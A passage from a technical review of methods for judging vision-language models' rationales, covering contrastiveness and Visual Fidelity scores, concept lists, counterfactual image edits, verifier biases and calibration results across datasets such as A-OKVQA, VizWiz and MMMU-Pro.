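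The overall results suggest that replies helped much less. Allowing clarification raised accuracy on MathVision from 36.71% to 37.66%, about 29 more correct answers, although the model made 880 requests. On MathVerse, accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The replying model may have misread the diagram, or the reasoning model may have asked for the wrong thing. A request is therefore a suggestion about where to look in the image, and someone still has to check that the detail exists and matters.

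This method also allows leakage, because the VLM sees the question and would earn the full reward for a description that states the correct answer. Stating an answer would help less here, since the small VLM is worse at mathematics than the reasoning model and would often be wrong. The reward also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Another weakness is that a text-only model asks only when it notices that a detail is missing. The claim that the sun is at its highest point seems to settle the question about the clock photo, so the model might answer "noon" without asking about the clock.

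### Listing the relevant details

With a list of the relevant details, one can check a rationale for omissions directly. Hossain and colleagues have a model write such a list for Concept Attribution, a score of their own that they added to ExCritique. GPT-5.4 receives the image, the question and the answer options, and lists up to seven visible facts that would help to answer the question. It doesn't see the rationale at this stage. In a second step, it decides whether the rationale mentions each fact, and it accepts paraphrases. If C is the set of listed concepts, E the rationale, and M(c, E) equals 1 when E mentions concept c and 0 when it does not, then

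Concept Attribution = (sum of M(c, E) over all c in C) / (number of concepts in C).

The score has an advantage over contrastiveness on questions about visible properties because it needs no masking. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is what colour a woman's umbrella is, and the listed concept is "woman's blue umbrella". Similarly, the list for the pink pants would contain the pink garment, and the rationale that mentioned pink pyjamas would probably get full marks instead of 0.073. Under the instructions, a repeated answer counts only if it also expresses the visual fact. For a colour question, the answer is the visual fact, so the score depends on whether the VLM and GPT-5.4 agree on the colour.

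The main fault of scoring a rationale by the concepts it mentions is that it can mention them all without settling the question. In the cow-and-sheep example, the rationale scored a perfect 1.000 for mentioning the cow and the sheep. Their presence fits a competitive relationship as well as a symbiotic one, and the rationale's contrastiveness score was only 0.479.

Equal weights can put rationales in the wrong order. Suppose the list for the clock photo has four concepts: a clock on the building, hands pointing to three, bright daylight, and shadows. A rationale that mentions everything except the hands scores 0.75, while one that mentions only the hands scores 0.25, even though only the second gives a good reason to prefer "afternoon" to "noon". A participant in the ExCritique study suggested weighting concepts by their relevance. For judging contrast, it would be better to record which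 alternatives each concept rules out, then count how many the mentioned concepts rule out between them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The score can be no better than the list of concepts it uses. Some participants found the concepts vague or irrelevant, and one pointed out that a list of visible facts leaves out the general knowledge that some questions require. The prompt sets no minimum number of concepts, so the list could be empty, which would leave the score undefined. A model that can write a good list can usually answer the question too, so the score is more useful for auditing a weaker VLM than for checking the best one available.

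Some evidence also weighs against turning such a list into instructions for the VLM. Yang and colleagues gave VLMs the categories of information that their questions covered and asked for a description of each. Compared with a plain request for a long caption, scores fell in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8% on average. The models tended to name each category without describing much. A VLM trained to maximise Concept Attribution might learn the same habit, since the formula only requires it to mention a concept.

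### Changing the details a rationale cites

If a model's explanation for identifying a tennis racket cites its strings, we can replace the strings with a solid surface and ask the question again. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment in five steps. In its racket example, the model gave the same answer for the edited picture, and its explanation still mentioned strings.

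1. Ask the VLM the question, and then ask it to explain its answer.
2. Have a language model extract the visual details that the explanation cites, up to two in the main experiments.
3. Have an image editor change one cited detail and leave the rest of the scene as it was.
4. Check that the edit changed more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and less than 30% of those outside it. Retry a failed edit once, and discard the case if it fails again.
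5. Ask the VLM the same question about the edited image, and have a language model judge the new answer and the new explanation.

The judge scores the answer 1 if it is consistent with the edited image and 0 if not, and scores the explanation the same way. The binary consistency score is the product of the two scores, averaged over the edits, so an edit counts as a success only if both the answer and the explanation are consistent with the image.

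Ding and colleagues used 300 image-question pairs, of which 160 came from OK-VQA, 80 from a dataset of driving scenes and 60 from a test of three-dimensional spatial reasoning. The first two results columns below cover the first edit, and the last covers both edits.

| Model | Consistent answers | Consistent explanations | Binary consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
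| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Answers were consistent more often than explanations, so the models sometimes gave a suitable answer while still citing something the editor had removed. Spatial questions were the hardest, with binary scores between 0.22 and 0.43.

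Small differences between the models' scores mean little. When Ding and colleagues used GPT-5.2 instead of Qwen3-235B to extract the details and judge the responses, Gemini's score fell from about 0.60 to about 0.54, below GLM's score in the table. The automatic judgements look reasonable, though. Two people independently assessed the same edits, and the automatic score matched their assessment in 83 of the 88 cases where they agreed.

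A VLM can be right to keep its answer after an image is edited. Suppose a VLM identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windshield, and the editor removes the headlights. The tyres and windshield are still enough to identify the car, so the answer should stay the same. The new explanation may mention that the headlights are missing or rely on the other parts, but it fails if it still cites the headlights. A changed answer counts as consistent only if the edit justifies the change. The judge therefore has to decide what the edited scene supports, which is harder than checking whether the answer changed.

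Ding and colleagues present the method as a way to find faults. A failure is evidence that the explanation does not match how the model responds to the image, but a pass means only that these particular edits exposed no inconsistency. Neither result shows how the model reached its answer internally.

The method cannot directly reveal an omitted detail because every edit starts from something in the explanation. The rationale for the clock photo mentions the sun, a clock and shadows, so the editor might remove the clock or lengthen the shadows. But it would have no instruction to move the clock's hands, because the rationale never mentions the time.

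The edits can still give a hint of a missing detail. If the editor removes everything the rationale cites and the model gives the same answer, something else must be producing that answer. This could be a visible detail the rationale left out, general knowledge, or a failure to detect the edits. Testing a particular omission would require editing an uncited detail, such as the clock's hands, and checking whether the answer changes. A list like the one used for Concept Attribution could supply candidates, though this combination is untested.

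### Computing the change that would make the alternative true

A search for an omitted detail can also start from the alternative answer. In *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues (2023) compute the smallest change to a scene that would turn the actual answer into the alternative. In their neurosymbolic system, neural networks handle perception and language while a logic program does the reasoning. The system works on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of simple geometric objects.

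An object detector converts the picture into a list of objects with their sizes, colours, materials, shapes and positions. A second network translates the question into a series of logical operations, and a logic program applies these to the list to get the answer. To explain why the answer is P rather than F, a solver searches for changes to the list that would make the program return F. It may add, remove or move an object, or change one of its other properties. Each type of change has a penalty, and the solver looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

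One question asks for the size of the cylinder to the left of the brown metal object that is to the left of the big sphere, and the answer is "small". The solver finds that making that cylinder large is enough to change the answer to "large". A full account of the reasoning would go from the sphere to the metal object and then to the cylinder, but the contrastive explanation goes directly to the cylinder and its size.

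The deciding detail can be a property that the question doesn't mention. In another example, the system compares the number of rubber objects to the left of a cube with the number of metal cylinders and finds them equal. Moving the cube 50 pixels to the left would make the numbers unequal, because a rubber cylinder would no longer be on its left. A rationale that described every object's colour and material but not the cube's position would omit the detail that decides between "yes" and "no".

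Lipton's Difference Condition requires two cases to compare, but most visual questions provide only one. In this approach, the solver constructs the second case, a scene in which the alternative is true, and the difference between the two scenes is a discriminating detail. Counterfactual testing like that of Ding and colleagues starts from the explanation and doesn't target a particular alternative, so it can miss that detail.

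On a sample of 5,000 questions, where the alternative could be any other answer, most explanations required one or two changes and none required more than five. Finding an explanation took 6.4 seconds on average, but the slowest took more than five minutes. Eiter and colleagues also used the method on wrong answers, with the correct answer as the alternative, and in their examples the explanations revealed mistakes by the object detector. When the correct answer is unknown, the search can be limited to changes in properties that the detector assigned with low confidence. If such a change would alter the answer, a person should inspect the objects involved.

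This method is hard to apply to photographs because it needs a list of objects with known properties and explicit rules for answering the question. CLEVR provides both, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a photograph shows noon or afternoon. One could ask a VLM what small change to the photograph would make "afternoon" the right answer, but its answer might leave out the clock, as the original rationale did, and the proposed change might not be the smallest. Even in CLEVR, the result depends on the weights the user assigns to different changes, and several changes may tie for the lowest weight.

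### Choosing a test

The choice depends largely on what is available.

| Test | Answer options | Correct answer | Image | Further answers from the VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastiveness score | needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Answering from the text alone | optional | needed | not needed | not needed |
| Requesting missing details | optional | not needed | needed for replies | needed for replies, unless another VLM gives them |
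| Concept Attribution | used in ExCritique | not needed | needed | not needed |
| Editing cited details | optional | not needed | needed | needed |
| Computing the smallest scene change | an alternative is needed | not needed | needed as a list of objects | not needed if the reasoning rules are available |

Contrastiveness is the natural test when the answer options are known and only the text is available. On a labelled dataset, a text-only model can also try to answer the question from the rationale, with the candidate answers masked and a control run on the question alone. This second test is especially useful for open-ended questions because nobody has to invent alternative answers.

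If the image is available but the original VLM is not, as with a collection of stored rationales, a stronger model can list the relevant visual details. The list is most useful when its items distinguish between the answer options, so an auditor should read the items missing from the rationale instead of relying on the overall share it covers. This method also suits questions about colour or written text better than contrastiveness does.

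Editing the image is useful when an auditor can query the VLM repeatedly and wants to know whether its answers depend on the details it cites. It is too slow and indirect for checking a single answer in daily use. The smallest-change method is the most precise of these tests, but for now it suits only scenes that a program can describe completely.

An application for blind users usually has the photograph and can query the VLM again, but it doesn't have the correct answer. It could use a text-only model to read the rationale and identify the detail most needed to decide between the plausible answers. For the clock photo, the application could query the VLM for the time on the clock and add the reply to the rationale. The reply might be wrong, so the application would still have to check it against the image.

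## Checking the cited details against the image

The contrastiveness calculation never uses the image, so an invented detail, such as clock hands pointing to twelve, can raise the score as much as a real one. A judge therefore also needs to know whether the cited details are in the picture.

Hossain and colleagues used ExCritique to filter for wrong answers with high contrastiveness and middling scores on the other measures. In one of the 11 resulting cases, sample 862, the VLM had wrongly said that two solutions had equal concentrations of green particles. Its rationale had a perfect contrastiveness score, but its Visual Fidelity, the share of its checkable claims that a verifier model confirms from the image, was 0.75. If there were four claims, one failed, presumably the one about the number of particles, on which the answer depends.

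### Turning a rationale into yes-or-no questions

He and colleagues calculate Visual Fidelity in three steps.

1. Give GPT-4o the question, the predicted answer and the rationale, but not the image. It writes yes-or-no questions about the visible details that the rationale mentions, phrased so that "yes" confirms the detail.
2. Give a verifier VLM (GPT-4o again, by default) the image and one of these questions at a time. It doesn't see the rationale, and it replies with one word.
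3. Divide the number of "yes" replies by the number of questions.

If there are K questions and aⱼ is the reply to question j, then

Visual Fidelity = (number of replies aⱼ that are "yes") / K.

The clock rationale makes two main claims about the image: there is a clock on the side of the building, and the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. If GPT-4o turns each claim into a question, the verifier should answer "yes" about the clock and "no" about the shadows. That gives 1/2 = 0.50, the score He and colleagues report.

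Their prompt also excludes some questions. In its example, a person wears a helmet while cycling on a busy street. The prompt allows the question of whether the street is busy. It excludes asking whether the person worries about head injuries, because no picture can show that, and whether the helmet is for safety, because that would only repeat the original question.

The prompt also tells GPT-4o to skip anything that the rationale describes as absent, so false claims of absence can go unchecked. The rationale for the "empty" surface depended on the false claim that nothing else was on it. If GPT-4o followed the instruction, it would generate questions about the black cat and the computer screen, but not about whether other objects were present. The rationale scored 0.50, so the verifier did reject something, but the prompt does not ensure that it tests the claim that nothing else was on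 the surface.

A verifier that has just read a confident rationale might accept its false details even with the image available, which is a good reason to keep the rationale from it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false visual statement, such as a wrong colour for a bathroom wall, at the start of a model's own reasoning. They tested ten open models on questions about everyday scenes that each model could otherwise answer. After a neutral sentence, the models were right 94.3% of the time on average, but after a false one they recovered the right answer only 49.8% of the time, although the image was available throughout. When a written description replaced the image, recovery rose to 86%.

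### How accurate are the checks?

He et al. had three experts audit 210 questions generated from 50 A-OKVQA and 50 VizWiz rationales. The experts found 95.2% of the questions correctly grounded in the rationale and the image. Where the image allowed a judgement, they found 95.0% of the verifier's answers correct.

These are good results, but a rationale has only about two questions on average, so one wrong reply can move its score by half. If errors are independent, a 5% error rate means about one rationale in ten has at least one wrong reply.

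The 95.0% also combines true details with false ones, and the check is meant to catch the false ones. Suppose 180 of 200 details are true. A verifier that confirms all 180, and also 10 of the 20 false ones, is right 95% of the time but misses half the errors. The error rate for false details alone would be more informative.

Verifiers are likely to do worse on false details. *VaPR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer "yes" even when "no" was right, and in Visual Fidelity a "yes" always counts in the rationale's favour. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examined the failures of models that grade visual reasoning step by step. In the largest group, 35.1% of failures, the grader missed a false description of the image.

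An easy way to control for this bias is to adapt a method researchers use to measure it. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, one with the right answer "yes" and the other with "no". An auditor could likewise ask the verifier whether the clock shows twelve and then whether it shows three. If the verifier confirms both, its answers are not based on the time the clock shows.

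He and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with two smaller open verifiers. The table gives averages over three VLMs' rationales on A-OKVQA and VizWiz.

| Verifier | Discriminability | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.109 | 0.168 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.061 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.154 | 0.196 |

They conclude that Visual Fidelity is stable across verifiers, but Gemma's discriminability as a verifier is little more than half of GPT-4o's. With Gemma as verifier, GPT-4o's rationales on VizWiz scored slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Qwen did better than GPT-4o, so a small verifier can be good enough. But these figures measure how well the score separates right predictions from wrong ones, not how often the verifier reads a detail correctly.

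In another test, two experts judged the fidelity of 100 rationales. They agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.68) and less well with the automatic score (0.51 and 0.49). This may be partly because the experts had to fail any rationale with even one wrong detail, whereas a score of 0.5 was enough to pass the automatic test. The experts would have to fail the clock rationale, for example, even though it would pass the automatic test.

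It also matters whether a model is checking its own rationale, as GPT-4o was. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open VLMs judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for each model's general leniency. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) pairs a VLM judge with an object detector, which is a more independent check because it shares no parameters with the model under test. The detector covers only concrete objects, though, so it could confirm that there is a clock but not what time it shows.

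### What the share of confirmed claims misses

Visual Fidelity gives every claim the same weight. If a rationale makes ten claims and only the deciding one is false, it scores 0.90. Adding true but irrelevant claims also raises the score. The clock rationale would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 with three such claims, for example about the building's windows, its roof and the sky.

Omissions don't lower the score. "There is a clock on the building" would get 1.00 as a rationale for "noon", "afternoon" or any other answer. A rationale with no visible details produces no questions, so the formula would divide by zero. The human experts had stricter instructions here too, and had to fail any rationale that mentioned nothing visible apart from the prediction.

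Some claims cannot be checked in an image. The cow-and-sheep rationale scored only 0.333 on Visual Fidelity, partly because it made general claims about grazing and how the animals relate to each other. Some participants in the ExCritique study also considered some verification questions irrelevant or uninformative, so the instruction to ask only about visible details does not always work.

One solution is to sort the claims before checking them. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) uses a VLM judge to separate the sentences that describe the image from those that reason about it, and scores only the descriptions. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation with human annotators of 0.93 on the sorting and 0.69 on whether the descriptions were true. *CoRGI* (2025) also starts by identifying the steps that need a visual check, then selects the relevant region of the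 image for each.

After sorting the claims, an evaluator still has to decide how to count the uncheckable ones. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), an average of 14.2% of reasoning steps were unverifiable, mostly because they were abstract or because something blocked the view. Treating these steps as unsupported or as neutral hardly changed the ranking of the models, but the choice can matter a great deal for a single rationale. If the cow-and-sheep rationale had one confirmed claim and two uncheckable ones, it would score 0.333 with the uncheckable claims counted as unsupported and 1.00 with them left out. Reporting separate counts of confirmed, contradicted and uncheckable claims is more informative than giving a single score.

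There are also alternatives to weighting all claims equally. The validation prompt in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) rejects a whole statement if any claim in it lacks support. This rule would correctly reject sample 862, but it would also reject a rationale that reads the clock correctly and miscounts the windows. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) gives a severity score to each false object, attribute or relationship. This is closer to what a judge needs, but a serious descriptive error may not affect the answer, and a slight one, such as a miscount of particles, can determine it.

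### Reading the two scores together

A rationale can do well or badly on either score, which gives four combinations.

| Visual Fidelity | Contrastiveness | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The details are mostly real and the text favours one answer | Whether the deciding detail is among the confirmed ones |
| High | Low | The details are real but fit several answers, or masking removed the evidence | What would separate the prediction from its strongest rival |
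| Low | High | The text argues for one answer, perhaps from false details | Which claims failed, and whether the argument needs them |
| Low | Low | The rationale gives little reason to believe the answer | The image itself |

Rationales with low fidelity and high contrastiveness are the most dangerous for someone who reads only the text, because the false details make the argument convincing. ExCritique has a preset filter for these cases. But the boundary between high and low is arbitrary, and with a cut-off of 0.5, sample 862 would count as high on both measures.

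A rationale can also score high on Visual Fidelity and contrastiveness because of different parts of its text. The rationale for "icing" has a Visual Fidelity of 1.00, but its near-perfect contrastiveness comes from general knowledge about cupcakes. Neither score measures whether the details confirmed in the image are the ones that rule out the other answers.

For questions about colour, Visual Fidelity recovers some of the information that masking removes. The rationale about the pink pyjamas scored 1.00 on fidelity and 0.073 on contrastiveness. The rationale about the black shirt, which a model called white, scored 0.00 on fidelity and 0.001 on contrastiveness. The contrastiveness scores are almost the same, but fidelity separates the right answer from the wrong one.

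### Average, product and minimum

He and colleagues tried three ways to combine Visual Fidelity (F) and contrastiveness (C) into one number: the average (F + C)/2, the product F × C, and the smaller of F and C. The table shows the results for five of the examples.

| Subject of the question | F | C | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupcakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
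| Two solutions | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Time of day | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Pants | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Cow and sheep | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The average lets a strength on one score make up for a weakness on the other. The clock and pants rationales both average 0.54, although one is mediocre on both scores and the other is accurate but offers almost no contrast. *VERDICT* (2026) combines the scores of three separate verifiers. It argues against simple averaging for the same reason and also accounts for how far the scores diverge.

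The minimum reflects only the weaker score, so a rationale with scores of 0.50 and 0.57 gets the same result as one with 0.50 and 1.00. The product is never higher than the minimum, and it is low for rationales that are moderately weak on both scores, since 0.7 × 0.7 is only 0.49. The product is not a joint probability, because the scores are not probabilities that can be multiplied this way. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the product separated right from wrong answers best overall, while the average had the lowest calibration error.

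Sample 862 scores at least 0.75 under all three rules, so none of them reveals its error. Weighting the claims equally hides the error before the scores are combined.

### Verifying the deciding claim

A better test for such cases is to find the claim that rules out the strongest rival answer and verify it separately. One way to find it is to delete each claim from the masked rationale in turn, recalculate the contrastiveness score, and choose the claim whose removal lowers the score most. If that claim fails verification, the rationale fails, regardless of its other claims. This procedure follows from the two formulas but still needs testing.

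The wording of a check can affect the answer. "Does the clock show twelve?" invites a "yes", while "What time does the clock show?" gives no hint of the expected answer. MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' method for checking answers, uses neutral questions like the second.

1. The VLM answers the original question again without seeing its earlier answer, which may produce a rival. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
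2. In a fresh context, the same VLM answers this question from the image, with both answers hidden.
3. The VLM compares the recorded observation with the two answers, shown in random order. It keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

On five sets of medical questions, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method, which also had the model describe the image before seeing the answer. But MirageCheck also accepted fewer right answers, about 62% compared with 74%, based on the reported balanced accuracies. On a smaller test set, leaving out the contrast between the two answers raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 53.0% to 72.4%, so the choice of question evidently matters.

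When Jin and colleagues only marked the relevant region of the image for the verifier, it did not reliably get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

MirageCheck's weak point is generating a rival answer to compare with the prediction. When a model answered again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, so there was usually no useful rival to compare. Contrastiveness scoring has an advantage because it starts with a list of alternatives. If the true answer is on the list, the check can target the difference between that answer and the prediction.

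*DoubleTake* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested focused questions on long documents with tables and charts. The system reads the pages twice, compares the two answers and asks a verifier, which sees neither answer, about one fact that would decide between them. Over 4,816 questions, accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 66.0% when the verifier received only the original question again and 64.6% with no verification. Focusing the question therefore added only about 38 correct answers. When exactly one of the two readings was right, the final answer was right 66.2% of the time, so even a well-chosen question often failed to identify the correct reading.

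For sample 862, the focused question would be how many green particles each solution contains. A verifier may miscount them, as the VLM may have, so it is worth asking a different model or enlarging each solution and counting its particles separately. If the counts differ, the claim that the concentrations are equal is false, and the rationale fails even if its other details are confirmed.

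## Testing whether the score can be trusted

In sample 862, a rationale for a wrong answer got a perfect contrastiveness score, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Finding out requires scoring many rationales for answers already known to be right or wrong, which He and colleagues did for 1,500 questions. They checked whether the scores were higher when the answers were right.

### The questions and the two measures

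They used 500 questions from each dataset. For A-OKVQA, these were the first 500 in the validation set, and for MMMU-Pro, the first 500 with ten options and a single image. For VizWiz, they skipped questions that most crowd workers had called unanswerable, so the results leave out most of the unreadable photographs, where a blind user most needs a warning.

LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o answered the questions. They wrote their rationales after answering, except on MMMU-Pro, where the reasoning came first.

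Discriminability, as before, is the gap between the mean scores of right and wrong predictions. Suppose a method scores five rationales 0.9 and five others 0.3. The answers are right for four of the rationales scored 0.9 and two of those scored 0.3. The six right answers average 0.70 and the four wrong ones 0.45, so discriminability is 0.25.

Calculating the expected calibration error (ECE) means grouping the predictions into bins by score and comparing each bin's mean score with its share of correct answers. With n_b of the N predictions in bin b,

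ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − mean score in b|.

In the example, 80% of the answers scored 0.9 are right, as are 40% of those scored 0.3. The score and the accuracy differ by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10.

A score can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. If the method gave all ten rationales 0.6, the ECE would be zero, because six of the ten answers are right, but discriminability would also be zero. Informativeness, which checks whether a rationale adds anything to the answer, came close to this. For Qwen on A-OKVQA, its ECE was 0.152, among the better results for that model, but its discriminability was 0.000. Nearly every rationale must have received a score of 1, because Qwen got 84.8% of these questions right and a constant score of 1 would also have an ECE of 0.152.

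ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports calibration mainly through plots for this reason, since a plot shows the direction of the error at each level of confidence.

Discriminability has a different weakness. It depends on how widely the scores are spread, so halving every score in the example would halve it to 0.125 without changing the order of the rationales. A measure based on order, such as AUROC, avoids this, but He and colleagues do not report it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

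### Results

The table averages the results over the three models. The last two columns also average over the three datasets.

| Score | Disc., A-OKVQA | Disc., VizWiz | Disc., MMMU-Pro | Disc., overall | ECE, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Informativeness | 0.017 | −0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Plausibility | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.275 |
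| Visual Fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of the last two scores | 0.187 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.234 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.283 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.149 | 0.233 |

Contrastiveness clearly separates right from wrong answers on A-OKVQA, where all three models had a discriminability between 0.24 and 0.29. It separates them less well on MMMU-Pro, where the small difference for LLaVA (0.047) was not statistically significant, and not at all on VizWiz.

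Multiplying contrastiveness by Visual Fidelity gives the best separation overall, which fits the idea that the two scores detect different faults. On VizWiz, however, the product does worse than Visual Fidelity alone because contrastiveness adds mostly noise.

The average of the two scores has the lowest ECE, but this depends on how often the models are right. The average tends to be high, which suits datasets where most answers are correct. On MMMU-Pro, which is much harder, the product of the scores had an ECE of 0.182, compared with 0.343 for the average. The product was also better calibrated on 100 of LLaVA's A-OKVQA answers that He and colleagues selected for a user study, half of them right and half wrong. The ECE of the average rose from 0.109 on the full set to 0.227 on this sample, while that of the product fell from 0.164 to 0.133. A combined score therefore needs to be recalibrated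 for the model and the type of question before it can be read as a confidence.

### What the comparison with alternatives adds

Simulatability measures only how well a rationale supports the predicted answer, so it is the natural baseline for contrastiveness. The overall difference in discriminability is small, at 0.119 against 0.100. Contrastiveness does much better on A-OKVQA, but simulatability does better on the other two datasets. Contrastiveness separates right answers from wrong ones better in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

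He et al. write that their scores "almost always" do better than the older ones, which is too strong for contrastiveness and discriminability. Their significance tests cannot confirm the claim, because they test whether each score separates right from wrong answers, not whether one score does so better than another. The claim is better supported for calibration, where contrastiveness had a lower ECE than simulatability in eight of the nine combinations and tied in the other.

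Even contrastiveness's lead on A-OKVQA depends on the alternatives. When the generated hard negatives replace the original options, its mean discriminability falls to 0.127, below simulatability's 0.150, which stays the same because simulatability doesn't use the other options. Some of the original lead may therefore come from easy distractors, which let a right answer such as "icing" score well on plausibility alone.

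The two scores also differ in their masking, because simulatability hides only the predicted answer. A fairer comparison would use the numerator of the contrastiveness formula, which is the entailment probability of the predicted answer and is already calculated for every rationale. If the numerator alone separated right from wrong answers as well as the full ratio, the alternatives would add nothing to the prediction of correctness. They could still help a reader see which rival answer the rationale has not ruled out.

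### The model's own confidence

Scoring a rationale takes several calls to other models, so using the VLM's own confidence would be simpler if it worked as well. He and colleagues tested this for LLaVA. They measured the probability that LLaVA assigned to the first token of its answer. They also asked LLaVA whether the answer was correct and compared its probabilities for "True" and "False".

| Score for LLaVA | Disc., A-OKVQA | ECE, A-OKVQA | Disc., MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro |
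|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.252 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.356 |
| True-or-false question | 0.032 | 0.253 | −0.001 | 0.772 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.243 | 0.176 | 0.047 | 0.221 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.558 |
| Product of the two | 0.320 | 0.164 | 0.090 | 0.144 |

On A-OKVQA, the first-token probability separates right from wrong answers about as well as contrastiveness and is much better calibrated. It is the better choice for someone who only wants to know whether LLaVA is right, and it takes almost no extra computation. On MMMU-Pro, it is poorly calibrated. Contrastiveness has a lower ECE there but is no better at separating right from wrong answers, and only the scores that include Visual Fidelity have a significant difference.

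The order of the output may explain part of the first-token result on MMMU-Pro. LLaVA wrote its reasoning before its answer, and once the reasoning has argued for option B, the letter B is almost certain to follow, whether or not the argument is sound. The probability of that letter then reflects the preceding text more than the model's uncertainty about the question.

Other models' confidence can be useless even on short answers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a general visual question answering dataset. The model's mean confidence was 0.999 but its accuracy was 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.443. Every prediction fell in the top confidence bin, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that its method of combining token probabilities over short answers may partly explain the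 result.

First-token probability also concerns the answer, while contrastiveness concerns the rationale for it. Combining them might predict correctness better than using either alone, but He and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the score failed on VizWiz

For GPT-4o on VizWiz, the discriminability of contrastiveness was −0.097, meaning the model's rationales scored higher when the dataset marked the answer wrong. Simulatability was lower still, at −0.130. He et al. attribute these results to the dataset's accepted answers, which are often too narrow.

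An expert inspected 20 GPT-4o answers that had been marked wrong, drawn at random from those with a Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. The number was 5 of 20 for Qwen and 3 of 20 for LLaVA. GPT-4o's answer "set up windows", for example, matched the title on the screen, but the dataset accepted only "windows" and versions of "windows 7 home premium". The accepted answers for the Toronto skyline were general descriptions such as "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers".

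These faults are real, but how common they are is uncertain. With only 20 cases, the true share for GPT-4o could be from about 39% to 78%. The sample also came only from errors with high fidelity, where valid answers should be most common, so the 60% does not apply to all of the roughly 80 answers marked wrong.

Faulty labels alone would also not make discriminability negative. Let c be the mean score of the answers marked right, w the mean score of the answers that really are wrong, and f the share of supposed errors that are valid. If the valid but rejected answers also score c on average, then

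discriminability = c − (f × c + (1 − f) × w) = (1 − f) × (c − w).

With f = 0.6, this is 40% of the true difference, which is positive as long as c is greater than w. The result can be negative only if the rejected answers, or the truly wrong ones, score higher than the accepted ones. He and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers score higher because GPT-4o often gave more specific answers than the crowd workers did and backed them with detailed rationales. Masking may add to the effect, since many accepted answers on VizWiz are probably colours or words on a label. Comparing the mean scores for different types of question would test this.

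Faulty labels explain even less of the result for LLaVA. Only 3 of the 20 inspected answers marked wrong were valid, and Visual Fidelity separated LLaVA's right and wrong answers well (0.240), so the labels were good enough to reveal a difference. Contrastiveness still reached only 0.041, which was not significant. The more likely causes are masking and poor generated alternatives, such as the pen and the laser pointer for the bottle of bacon bits.

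One published example of a faulty label is doubtful. A VizWiz user asked "What's this?" about a dim, blurry photograph, and Qwen answered "keyboard". The accepted answers included "monitor", "laptop", "computer screen" and "tv". Qwen's rationale described an electronic keyboard or synthesizer, with keys like a piano's, next to what looked like a computer monitor. The rationale scored 1.00 on Visual Fidelity and 0.999 on contrastiveness.

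He and colleagues treat "keyboard" as a valid answer that names the other prominent object in the picture. But one accepted answer suggests that the keys belong to a laptop. If they do, "keyboard" is defensible while the rationale about a musical instrument is false, and the verifier confirmed it anyway. Marking the answer right would then improve the discriminability of both scores, even though both were close to their maximum for a false description. Someone therefore has to check the rationale against the photograph as well as correct the labels.

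### Agreement with experts

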